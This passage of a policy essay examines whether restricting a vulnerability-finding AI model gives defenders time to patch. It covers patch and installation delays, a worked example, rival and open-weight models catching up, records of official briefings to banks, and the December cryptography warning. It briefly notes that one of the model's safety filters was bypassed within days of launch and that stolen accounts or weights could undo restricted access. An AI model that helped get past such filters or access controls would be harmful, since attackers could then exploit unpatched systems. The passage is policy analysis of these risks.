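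Microsoft's published totals are an indication of how much is missing from the ledger. The company patched more than 1,400 flaws in October, exceeding its previous record for a whole year, 1,261 in 2020 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It patched another 1,093 in November, which took the total for 2026 above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 a month.

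Microsoft credits AI for the increase in fixes, but restricted access to Mythos can't explain all of it. The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) attributes the increase to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many known flaws Microsoft has yet to repair.

Most of the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger are probably bookkeeping errors, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that Anthropic had recorded twice. VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. VulnCheck's June review offers better evidence for this, since it found several patches that were older than Anthropic's reports of the flaws, which means the maintainers had fixed those flaws without Mythos.

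Repair goes much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though "issues" is a looser category than vulnerabilities. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen's site runs a small AI scanner that has reported 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits checking every finding and attaching proof before reporting it. He is describing his own product, but his explanation fits what happened at curl.

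### How long organisations take to install a patch

Organisations often take months to install a patch. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to use and 107 days for others. These figures from the rating agency Moody's cover organisations of all kinds and are based on data from February 2026, before Mythos. Moody's also found that in any given month, close to 40% of organisations had at least one exploited flaw that had been open for more than 45 days (SecureWorld, *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows*).

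Banks may be quicker than this, because supervisors check on them, or slower, because they test updates to payment systems for longer. British regulators evidently think many are too slow. In November they told financial firms to stop relying on periodic patching. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that they encouraged "hot patching", which installs a fix automatically without interrupting the service. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 64% of respondents said frontier AI had increased management attention to patching more than to anything else, but this doesn't show whether they now patch faster.

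Suppliers cause part of the delay in patching. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports a call for European authorities to act on poor patching by large technology companies. A bank that installs every update overnight is still exposed if its supplier takes three months to write a fix.

Together these times are much longer than the Mythos delay. If a software maker uses its full 90 days and its customers then take the median 87, half of the affected systems are still unpatched 177 days (almost six months) after the original report. Even if the maker had released a patch on 7 April, at the usual pace most systems would still have lacked it when Fable 5 came out.

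### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a restricted model can find 1,000 serious flaws in the software a group of banks uses. Defenders find 100 of them a week, so finding them all takes ten weeks. Each flaw stays open until the banks install the patch. Once attackers get the same model, they can find any flaw that is still open, including those the defenders have not found.

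| Invented case | Found per week | Fixed per week | Weeks to install | Open after 6 weeks | Open after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow repair | 100 | 10 | 4 | 980 | 780 |
| Slow repair, faster search | 200 | 10 | 4 | 980 | 780 |
| Fast repair | 100 | 50 | 4 | 900 | 0 |
| Fast repair, slow installation | 100 | 50 | 12 | 1,000 | 300 |

The number of flaws closed during a delay is the number fixed per week times the number of weeks left after subtracting installation time, up to the total number of flaws. With slow repair, where defenders fix 10 flaws a week and installation takes four weeks, a six-week delay closes 10 × (6 − 4) = 20 flaws.

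A six-week delay achieves little in any of these cases, because installing the first patches takes most of that time. If installation takes 12 weeks, a six-week delay closes no flaws. If repair is fast and installation takes four weeks, extending the delay to six months closes the remaining 900 flaws. A developer that released the model after six weeks would lose most of the benefit, which would have come soon afterwards.

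With slow repair, the same extension closes only 200 more flaws, and closing all 1,000 would take two years. Extending the delay from six months to a year would close another 260. Doubling the rate of repair during the original six months would close another 220, nearly as many, without delaying the release further. Repair capacity is the limit in this case, and funding maintainers would help more than a later release date.

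If repair is slow, searching faster only lengthens the list of flaws that defenders know about but have not fixed, from 580 to 980 after six weeks, and that list would be very valuable to a thief.

Open-source software in 2026 looks like the slow-repair case, with about 150 reports a week and 23 patches. Microsoft seems to repair its software quickly, but customers are slow to install the patches. A longer delay would therefore help protect a bank's Windows machines more than the open-source libraries in its payment software. Paying people to write and check patches would help the libraries more, as would sending maintainers a proposed patch with each report, which Anthropic's policy promises to do when its tools can produce one. The new US clearinghouse could help by putting the reports in order, but people would still need to write the patches.

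### Whether restricted access holds

All of this assumes that attackers don't have the model while defenders work. Outsiders know more about how well filters work than about how well identity checks work, because researchers can attack a public filter and publish the result. One of Fable 5's filters failed within days of launch, and in November Anthropic still judged its classifiers too weak for more capable models.

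A way around a filter shortens the delay only if it gives attackers something they didn't already have. According to Anthropic, the June weakness gave them nothing new, so defenders lost very little time. A method that unlocked the model's full ability to write exploits would have ended the delay for anyone who learned of it.

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about unauthorised use of restricted models. Only they can see when someone starts using a verified account at odd hours from a new country, and they may not be able to tell whether that person is a thief or a travelling employee. OpenAI's decision to require hardware-backed passkeys from September suggests that it saw stolen and shared logins as a real weakness, though it may have acted before anyone exploited it. Theft of the model weights would be worse. The international review found no confirmed case of this, but it covers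 only the period before Mythos.

Access has also widened during the restricted period. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by early October Anthropic had merged Project Glasswing and its verification programme into three tiers. More defenders can now apply, which also means there are more accounts for attackers to steal. An attacker who could not have gained access to Mythos Preview in April may have a better chance in December, so the eight months of restriction did not give the same protection throughout.

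Keeping the restricted model completely secret would not hide the flaws it finds, because attackers can use a public model to work backwards from each of Microsoft's 1,400 fixes in October. If a customer then takes 87 days to install the patch, the restricted model has in effect helped attackers find a flaw they can still exploit. Access to the model therefore protects most people when it goes to companies that can update their customers' machines automatically. It may harm customers who install patches slowly.

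Restrictions can also fail by keeping defenders out. During the export controls in June, partners could keep installing patches, but for at least two weeks they could not use Mythos 5 to look for more flaws. *Policy Pulse* (2026) notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. A bank that plans six months of scanning with an American model has to allow for losing access to it partway through.

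### How soon others catch up

By 16 April, nine days after the Mythos announcement, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) was describing OpenAI's own cybersecurity model as an answer to Mythos. How soon anyone matched Mythos Preview depends on the version and the test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
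| By mid-June | GPT-5.5 | The public | Matched the first tested version on one simulated network, but not the newer one |
| 16 June | GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | Stalled about a third of the way through the same network |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Not yet released | OpenAI gave it a higher cyber rating than any earlier model |

*Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk between 1 and 3 September, making it the first model to reach that level. During the evaluation, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and scored full marks on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write exploits. So a leading rival had a model of at least similar strength about five months after April, and quite possibly sooner.

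Whether a rival's comparable model ends the delay depends on how the rival releases it. If the rival also restricts access, attackers gain nothing directly, but they could now steal such a model from either company. If the rival releases it with filters, the delay ends for people who can get around them. If the rival makes the weights downloadable, the delay ends for everyone who can afford to run the model.

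The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to Poireault's article on the Moody's report. Its earlier estimate was six to ten months. Counting from 7 April, the new estimate suggests that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. However, Epoch AI judged Mythos to be about seven months ahead of trend, so matching it could take longer than matching an ordinary frontier model. GLM-5.2's poor result in the summer is consistent with this. The cost of running such a large model would also hold back small criminal groups for a while, but would hardly hinder a state.

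A lead of four to seven months over open models may be too short for defenders. A flaw that takes 90 days to fix is still open in half of the affected systems after almost six months, by which time an open model may be able to find it. On these figures, two months was too short for most patches to reach the machines that needed them. A delay of a year would last longer than the lead it was meant to protect, unless the gap widened again. Postponing the next model's training, as Anthropic did in November, can also help by giving defenders more time to deal with the flaws current models have found before a better model finds more.

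### Whether maintainers fix the worst flaws first

The best reply to a repair rate of 4% or 12% is that both figures count every flaw equally, although attackers use very few of them. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, a Microsoft analysis, find that real attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Krebs's October article cites Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, who counted only 26 Microsoft flaws added this year to CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws by then.

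In the worked example, suppose that 100 of the 1,000 flaws are dangerous, and that the defenders find those first and the makers fix them first. Even at ten fixes a week, the makers finish the dangerous ones in ten weeks, and the banks have installed those patches by week fourteen. After six months, 780 flaws are still open and the repair record looks terrible, but the delay has achieved most of its purpose.

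Anthropic says it gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so something like this may be happening. But prioritizing depends on accurate severity ratings. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers can hardly use the ratings to decide where to start if nine out of ten reports are marked urgent. CISA's catalogue is a better guide, but CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has used it in an attack. The catalogue also reflects a period when exploits were hard to write. Attackers who can write them easily may use many more kinds of flaw, or combine several minor ones.

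The evidence on installing patches is even less encouraging. In Moody's data, organisations patched flaws that were already under attack only 20 days sooner than other flaws, which would make little difference against an attacker who needs hours. So the reply is plausible for the people who write patches but weak for those who install them. In October the Financial Conduct Authority warned that existing controls at financial firms could not keep up with the risks from AI (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

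Anthropic's dashboard already allows part of a test, because it lets anyone filter the counts by severity and compare the share of critical flaws that maintainers have patched with the share of minor ones. The outside firms' severity ratings are the fairer basis for this comparison because the firms rate flaws before anyone has fixed them, although their ratings cover only the findings they have reviewed. Maintainers usually rate a flaw when they publish an advisory about it, often alongside the fix, so their ratings would make almost any group of flaws look well repaired. Anthropic could add the median number of days from report to patch at each severity level.

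Supervisors would have to supply the data on how quickly banks install patches. They could choose fifty serious flaws in software that many banks use and ask each bank when it patched each one. The European Central Bank is well placed to do this because the banks that owed it action plans by 31 October include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). Comparing the results by bank size would show whether small banks lag as far behind as supervisors fear.

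The most direct test is to examine cases where attackers used a flaw that Mythos or another Claude model found first. VulnCheck has identified two such cases among 442, too few to show a pattern. One was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. If later cases mostly involve flaws whose patches had been available for months, the weak point is installation, and a longer delay would have helped only customers who were still working through their updates. If they mostly involve flaws that maintainers knew about but had not fixed, funding should go to repairing flaws.

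## How consultation should be conducted and recorded

Defenders can use a delay only if they know about it, and what they learn depends on how developers and officials run their briefings. The four views also differ on how to run these briefings. A developer that wants to keep the final decision will prefer private meetings at which officials can only advise. Supporters of government review want written findings, and some want those findings to bind the company. Financial authorities want early notice, which in practice means being told in confidence. Supporters of wide release distrust private meetings because officials and companies can choose who is informed.

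### What an unrecorded warning does to a bank

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's candidate at Cornell Law School, argues for written records in Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The chief executives of Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs attended the Treasury meeting of 7 April. JPMorgan's chief executive was invited but could not attend. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve published no account of the meeting and declined to answer reporters' questions, so the executives left with a serious warning but no statement of what they had to do about it.

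Shah argues that a meeting without paperwork still has legal effects. Suppose intruders break into one of these banks in August through the kind of flaw the officials described in April, and stop its payments for two days. Shareholders and regulators will ask what the chief executive learned in April and what the bank did next.

The shareholders might sue the directors. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, directors must try in good faith to run a system that reports the company's main risks to the board, and must act on the warning signs it reveals. Directors who persistently fail to do so can be personally liable. No court has decided whether a warning from the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve counts as such a sign.

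Investors might also complain that the bank's public filings omitted what its chief executive knew. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires public companies to disclose material cyber risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would care about, and to describe how the board oversees them. After 7 April, the bank's lawyers had to judge whether its filings were still adequate, but they had no text of the warning to compare them with.

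Liability for weak security comes from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair business practices. Courts have applied it to companies whose security was unreasonable given what they knew. A bank that has heard the warning knows more, so defences that were reasonable before may no longer be.

These dangers are not equally serious. Suits against directors rarely succeed because shareholders have to show bad faith, and Delaware judges dismissed such claims after the breaches at Marriott and SolarWinds. The Federal Trade Commission Act exempts banks from the commission's enforcement, so a bank regulator would have to bring the case, or a private plaintiff would have to rely on the Act's standard in a claim under another law. The disclosure problem seems the most likely to matter in practice, since a bank's lawyers have to review its filings regularly whether or not anyone sues. A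 record could also help the bank by showing that it had understood the warning and responded sensibly.

### Shah's four rules

Shah wants the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, two other bank regulators and CISA to issue joint guidance. They could do this by supervisory letter, which is quicker than a formal rule because it needs no public comment period.

| Question | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| When should officials call a meeting? | When a credible technical assessment finds a model materially better than earlier tools at finding or exploiting flaws, there is evidence of its use on software that supervised firms run, and ordinary supervisory channels are inadequate |
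| Who must attend? | The chief executive, in person, of each systemically important bank, of other financial institutions that US authorities have designated as systemically important, and of major energy and healthcare organisations that the agencies select |
| What must officials write down? | A summary, which they send to attendees within a set period and may keep confidential |
| What must attendees do? | Give the summary to the board's risk committee, document their analysis and response, and include the findings in their regular cyber risk assessments |

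The conditions for a meeting would give firms fair notice without binding agencies, which could still call a meeting in other circumstances or decline to call one when all the conditions applied. As an example of the problems with improvising, Shah cites the emergency orders that the Transportation Security Administration issued after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline, and then had to revise over two years.

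The attendance rule is the weakest of the four. It would not bring in a company whose payment software forty banks use, although that company would have to write the patch, and it leaves unclear whether clearing houses would have to attend. Chief executives can order a bank to act, but most would understand a technical briefing better with their head of security present. Shah also leaves the deadline for the summary blank. Attackers can build an exploit within hours, so a summary that arrived a month later would be useful only to lawyers.

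### Whether records discourage candour

Shah anticipates the objection that officials have good reasons to keep such meetings off paper. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and officials may find it harder to change course once they have put a view in writing. He replies that by holding the meeting, officials have already lost much of their freedom to change course. Each bank's lawyers are now working out their own version of what the meeting required, and officials cannot correct these versions because they never see them.

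This addresses the worry about precedent better than the worry about candour. An official who expects lawyers to read the summary may leave out the most useful information, such as which supplier worries her most. Shah relies on the bank examination privilege, which lets supervisors keep their dealings with banks out of court. But judges can override the privilege for good cause, and it protects officials' opinions better than it protects facts, such as the fact that a model found a serious flaw in a particular program.

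The objection loses force because the summary would record what officials told the banks and could leave out what the banks said about their own weaknesses. Frankness matters most when banks discuss those weaknesses, and supervisors can collect that information privately from each bank. Keeping the April meeting off paper also failed to keep it secret, because people familiar with it talked to Bloomberg.

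The Federal Reserve already compromises by publishing full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Officials could likewise publish cyber briefings after a delay, once firms have installed the patches. Shah offers no evidence on how much a record would reduce candour, and the opposite claim is mostly intuition. Officials could test this with little effort by writing summaries of the next few meetings and asking attendees whether anything they needed was missing.

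### The rules that only companies could read

In August 2026 the White House kept its consultation rules private, showing its framework for reviewing models only to companies that might take part. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". A company can ignore a voluntary rule, and if the rule is also secret, outsiders won't notice that it has.

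Forlini could not establish whether the administration's secrecy was meant to protect national security, avoid comments from outside experts or do something else. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* suggests one possible reason, that detailed tests of hacking ability could give attackers a roadmap. That would justify classifying the benchmark, which the executive order had already done, but not hiding which agency decides, how long it has or how a developer can appeal.

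Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand, had asked for those details on 3 August. They wanted a public framework and an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Splitting the document this way would have addressed most of McGuire's objection without publishing the tests.

Secrecy also affected who could influence the draft. Campus Technology cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments asking to be allowed to run A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, during development without government interference. The White House agreed. The request may well be sensible, but banks and small developers had no chance to contest it. They also could not question the reported decision to leave open models out of the scheme, although banks have to defend themselves against those models too.

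### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Officials faced a harder decision about secrecy in December, when they learned of a danger that nobody could fix quickly. On 2 December the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks the same day to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA also wrote of "a significant threat", and that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

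The notices are compatible. A spy can copy encrypted files today and decrypt them years later, so operators of secret networks may need to act quickly even if banks are not at immediate risk. The American agencies did not explain this. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, was clearer the next day. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. When asked why the details were secret, he referred questions to the NSA.

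By then others had offered their own interpretations. Matthew Prince is chief executive of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. On the evening of 2 December he wrote: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Torpey (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*, reports that Prince then told followers to assume that the discoveries affected RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main older methods of securing web traffic. Torpey also reports that when asked whether someone had cracked a common form of RSA, Prince replied that there were "things worse than that", then deleted the reply.

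Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to about $50,900, and the cryptocurrency market lost roughly $200 billion in 24 hours. Prince was one of several causes. Traders were also reacting to the official warnings, and four bitcoin wallets that had been idle since around 2010 had suddenly moved their coins. Forced sales by traders who had borrowed to invest may have deepened the fall. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online fears that the banking sector would become vulnerable within days or weeks.

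On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the findings were theirs. The companies had promptly reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They ruled out any effect on the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and any link to lattice research that Anthropic had published days earlier. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin, then at about $43,300, rose roughly 3% but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The reassurance may have come too late to have much effect, though other factors had also contributed to bitcoin's fall since September.

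### Why vague and precise warnings both do harm

The finder of an ordinary software flaw can usually wait for the patch before publishing the details, but replacing cryptography takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 for their own systems, and the NCSC's deadline for the most important British systems is the end of 2030. Officials can't stay silent for that long, because few organisations would rush to replace encryption they believed to be sound. But if officials name the algorithm, every hostile state with a good model will know to attack it, years before most users have replaced it.

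A vague warning may avoid this, but it leaves investors to guess, and many of them will sell before they find out what the problem is. It may also fail to keep the secret. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied the methods that the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves. Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, objected that the NSA had dropped one of those curves years ago, so its guidance might prove little. Attackers can make the same inference as Valsorda, and if he is right, the agencies caused a panic and still gave attackers a hint about the problem.

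Ruling things out helps only up to a point, because each method that officials clear leaves attackers with fewer to search. If five methods are in common use and one is weak, clearing the other four reassures their users but also reveals which one is weak. It is safer to clear a use than a method, as Whitehouse did with bank accounts, because depositors learn what they need to know while attackers learn very little about the mathematics.

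Outside checking would help too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack put working systems at risk. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that anyone can verify a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code. In December, nobody outside the briefed group could verify anything. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Soghoian (2026) acknowledges that those who knew had to keep quiet or risk losing access to the information. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, rather than the NSA to speak for the government.

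Letting cryptographers disclose everything would reveal the algorithm. A narrower version could work, in which a few named academics read the findings and publish one agreed paragraph on who needs to act and how soon. Financial authorities could also have read the drafts. None signed the joint statement of 2 December, although the Federal Reserve knows better than the NSA how traders read an ambiguous sentence. It might at least have suggested waiting for the weekend, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, because stock exchanges are closed then, though bitcoin still trades.

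The companies' advisory relationship with the government may have ended that same week. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. A day earlier, the companies had warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the report is right, a written record becomes more important, because a company that wants to challenge an order must show what the agency ordered and under which law.

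### Trading on a briefing

Anyone briefed before a public warning could make a lot of money by trading on it. A person who had bet $10 million on a fall in bitcoin just before Prince's posts, and closed the bet at the low, would have made about $1.4 million. Cloudflare's shares rose 15% the next day, according to Landymore (2026), in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet*. The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled* reports gains of 13.5% for CrowdStrike and 14% for Palo Alto Networks, two security companies that are also partners in Project Glasswing. Prince had told a follower that he held no cryptocurrency, but that does not address his interest in Cloudflare. These price moves are not evidence that anyone traded on the briefing, but they show why someone should keep a list of who received it.

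The April meeting is harder to assess. Anthropic announced Mythos the same day, so the model's existence was hardly inside information after the meeting, though JPMorganChase, as a launch partner, must have known something earlier. If officials named a software company whose products had especially bad flaws, a bank could have bet against that company's shares. Without a record of the meeting, nobody can establish whether officials named one.

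US law bans trading on material, non-public information when the trade breaches a duty, either to a company's shareholders or to whoever supplied the information in confidence. A bank that has signed a confidentiality agreement with Anthropic has such a duty, but a chief executive who hears the same information at the Treasury, on no stated terms, may not have one. In 2022 a federal appeals court overturned fraud convictions over trades on leaked Medicare payment plans, partly because it did not regard an agency's confidential plans as "property" under the laws in question. Officials could close much of this gap by asking attendees to agree in writing, before the briefing, to keep it confidential and not to trade on it.

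EU law is stricter. The Market Abuse Regulation bans people from trading on what they know, or should know, is inside information, even if they owe no one a duty. The information must be precise, non-public and likely to move the price significantly. A named flaw in a listed company's main product could qualify. A hint that something is wrong with encryption might be too vague, even though such hints moved prices sharply in December. The EU's law on crypto-assets has similar bans that cover bitcoin.

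Under the US rule Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to selected investors or securities firms must also publish it, unless the recipients have agreed to keep it confidential. The rule did not apply to Anthropic in April, when it was private, but it has applied since the November share offering that Ortutay reported. If a delay to its next model would matter to investors, Anthropic now needs a confidentiality agreement before it tells a bank with a trading business about it. The rule does not cover disclosures to government agencies.

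Banks have internal barriers that keep confidential information from their traders, and US brokers must have written policies to prevent its misuse. Shah's rule that the chief executive must attend is awkward because a chief executive oversees the people on both sides of those barriers. Shah also requires the summary to go to a board committee, which would spread the information further. Both rules are workable if the bank records everyone who has seen the summary and stops them from trading in the affected shares until the news is public.

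### Banks that are also customers

JPMorganChase was invited to the April meeting as a bank that officials wanted to warn, but it was already using Mythos as Anthropic's partner. It could therefore tell officials what Mythos found in a real bank. It also had a stake in the answer if officials asked whether other banks should have the model, since a bank with access may prefer to keep its advantage over rivals, while those without access have an interest in ending it.

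A customer may also hesitate to criticise a supplier that can withdraw the product, and big banks may want other business from the same companies. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September, two months before Anthropic's offering, that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking share sales. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan are among the leading arrangers of such sales. A bank hoping to earn fees from them had some reason not to tell a regulator that a developer's filters were poor.

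Officials can have conflicts of interest too. The NSA helps decide how much the public learns about weak encryption, and it also collects intelligence by breaking encryption. Sabin (2026) notes in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that President Trump's family has investments tied to digital currencies, whose prices moved with the government's wording in December. Sabin does not suggest that the investments affected the wording.

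Officials could ask each participant to declare its contracts with the developer, any fees it expects and any relevant investments, and then limit its role accordingly. Excluding everyone with an interest would leave officials consulting people who had never used the model. For example, JPMorganChase could report what the model found in its systems, while supervisors with no contract with the developer could advise on which bank should get the model next.

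### Features that someone could check afterwards

Suppose a developer wants to open a restricted model to a wider group on 1 June and begins consulting on 1 May. A reviewer could judge the consultation later if the participants had done the following:

- Before the first meeting, the developer publishes the criteria that would make it wait, such as a trick that lets a beginner get working exploits past the filters. The reviewer compares them with the test results and the decision.
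- Officials have until 22 May to object. They can extend the deadline once, for a stated number of days and with a reason. The dates show whether a delay came from the evidence or from a slow office.
- Officials put their advice and the reason for it on one page, with technical details in a secret annex. If the developer rejects the advice, it writes down why.
- Someone keeps a dated list of who learned what, with their declared interests. Market regulators can compare it with trading records.
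- Six months later, a body that took no part reads everything, including the annex, and publishes its conclusions. In the US this could be the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

Participants can later prove that they have not changed a secret document if they publish its hash on the day they write it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one word of the file produces a different string. Anthropic and OpenAI could have published the hash of a file containing their findings and the dates of discovery. If they had added random text to the file to prevent guessing, attackers would have learned nothing from the hash. Once the companies released the file, anyone could have confirmed that it was unchanged, though not that its contents were true.

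The later review should also examine warnings that turned out to be exaggerated. In October, newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, raised fears of a widespread internet failure but proved much harder to exploit than early warnings had suggested. Sabin worries that after enough such episodes, fewer people will believe a warning that is accurate. A published record of which warnings proved right would give a bank's security chief some basis for deciding whether staff should work through the weekend to respond to the next one.
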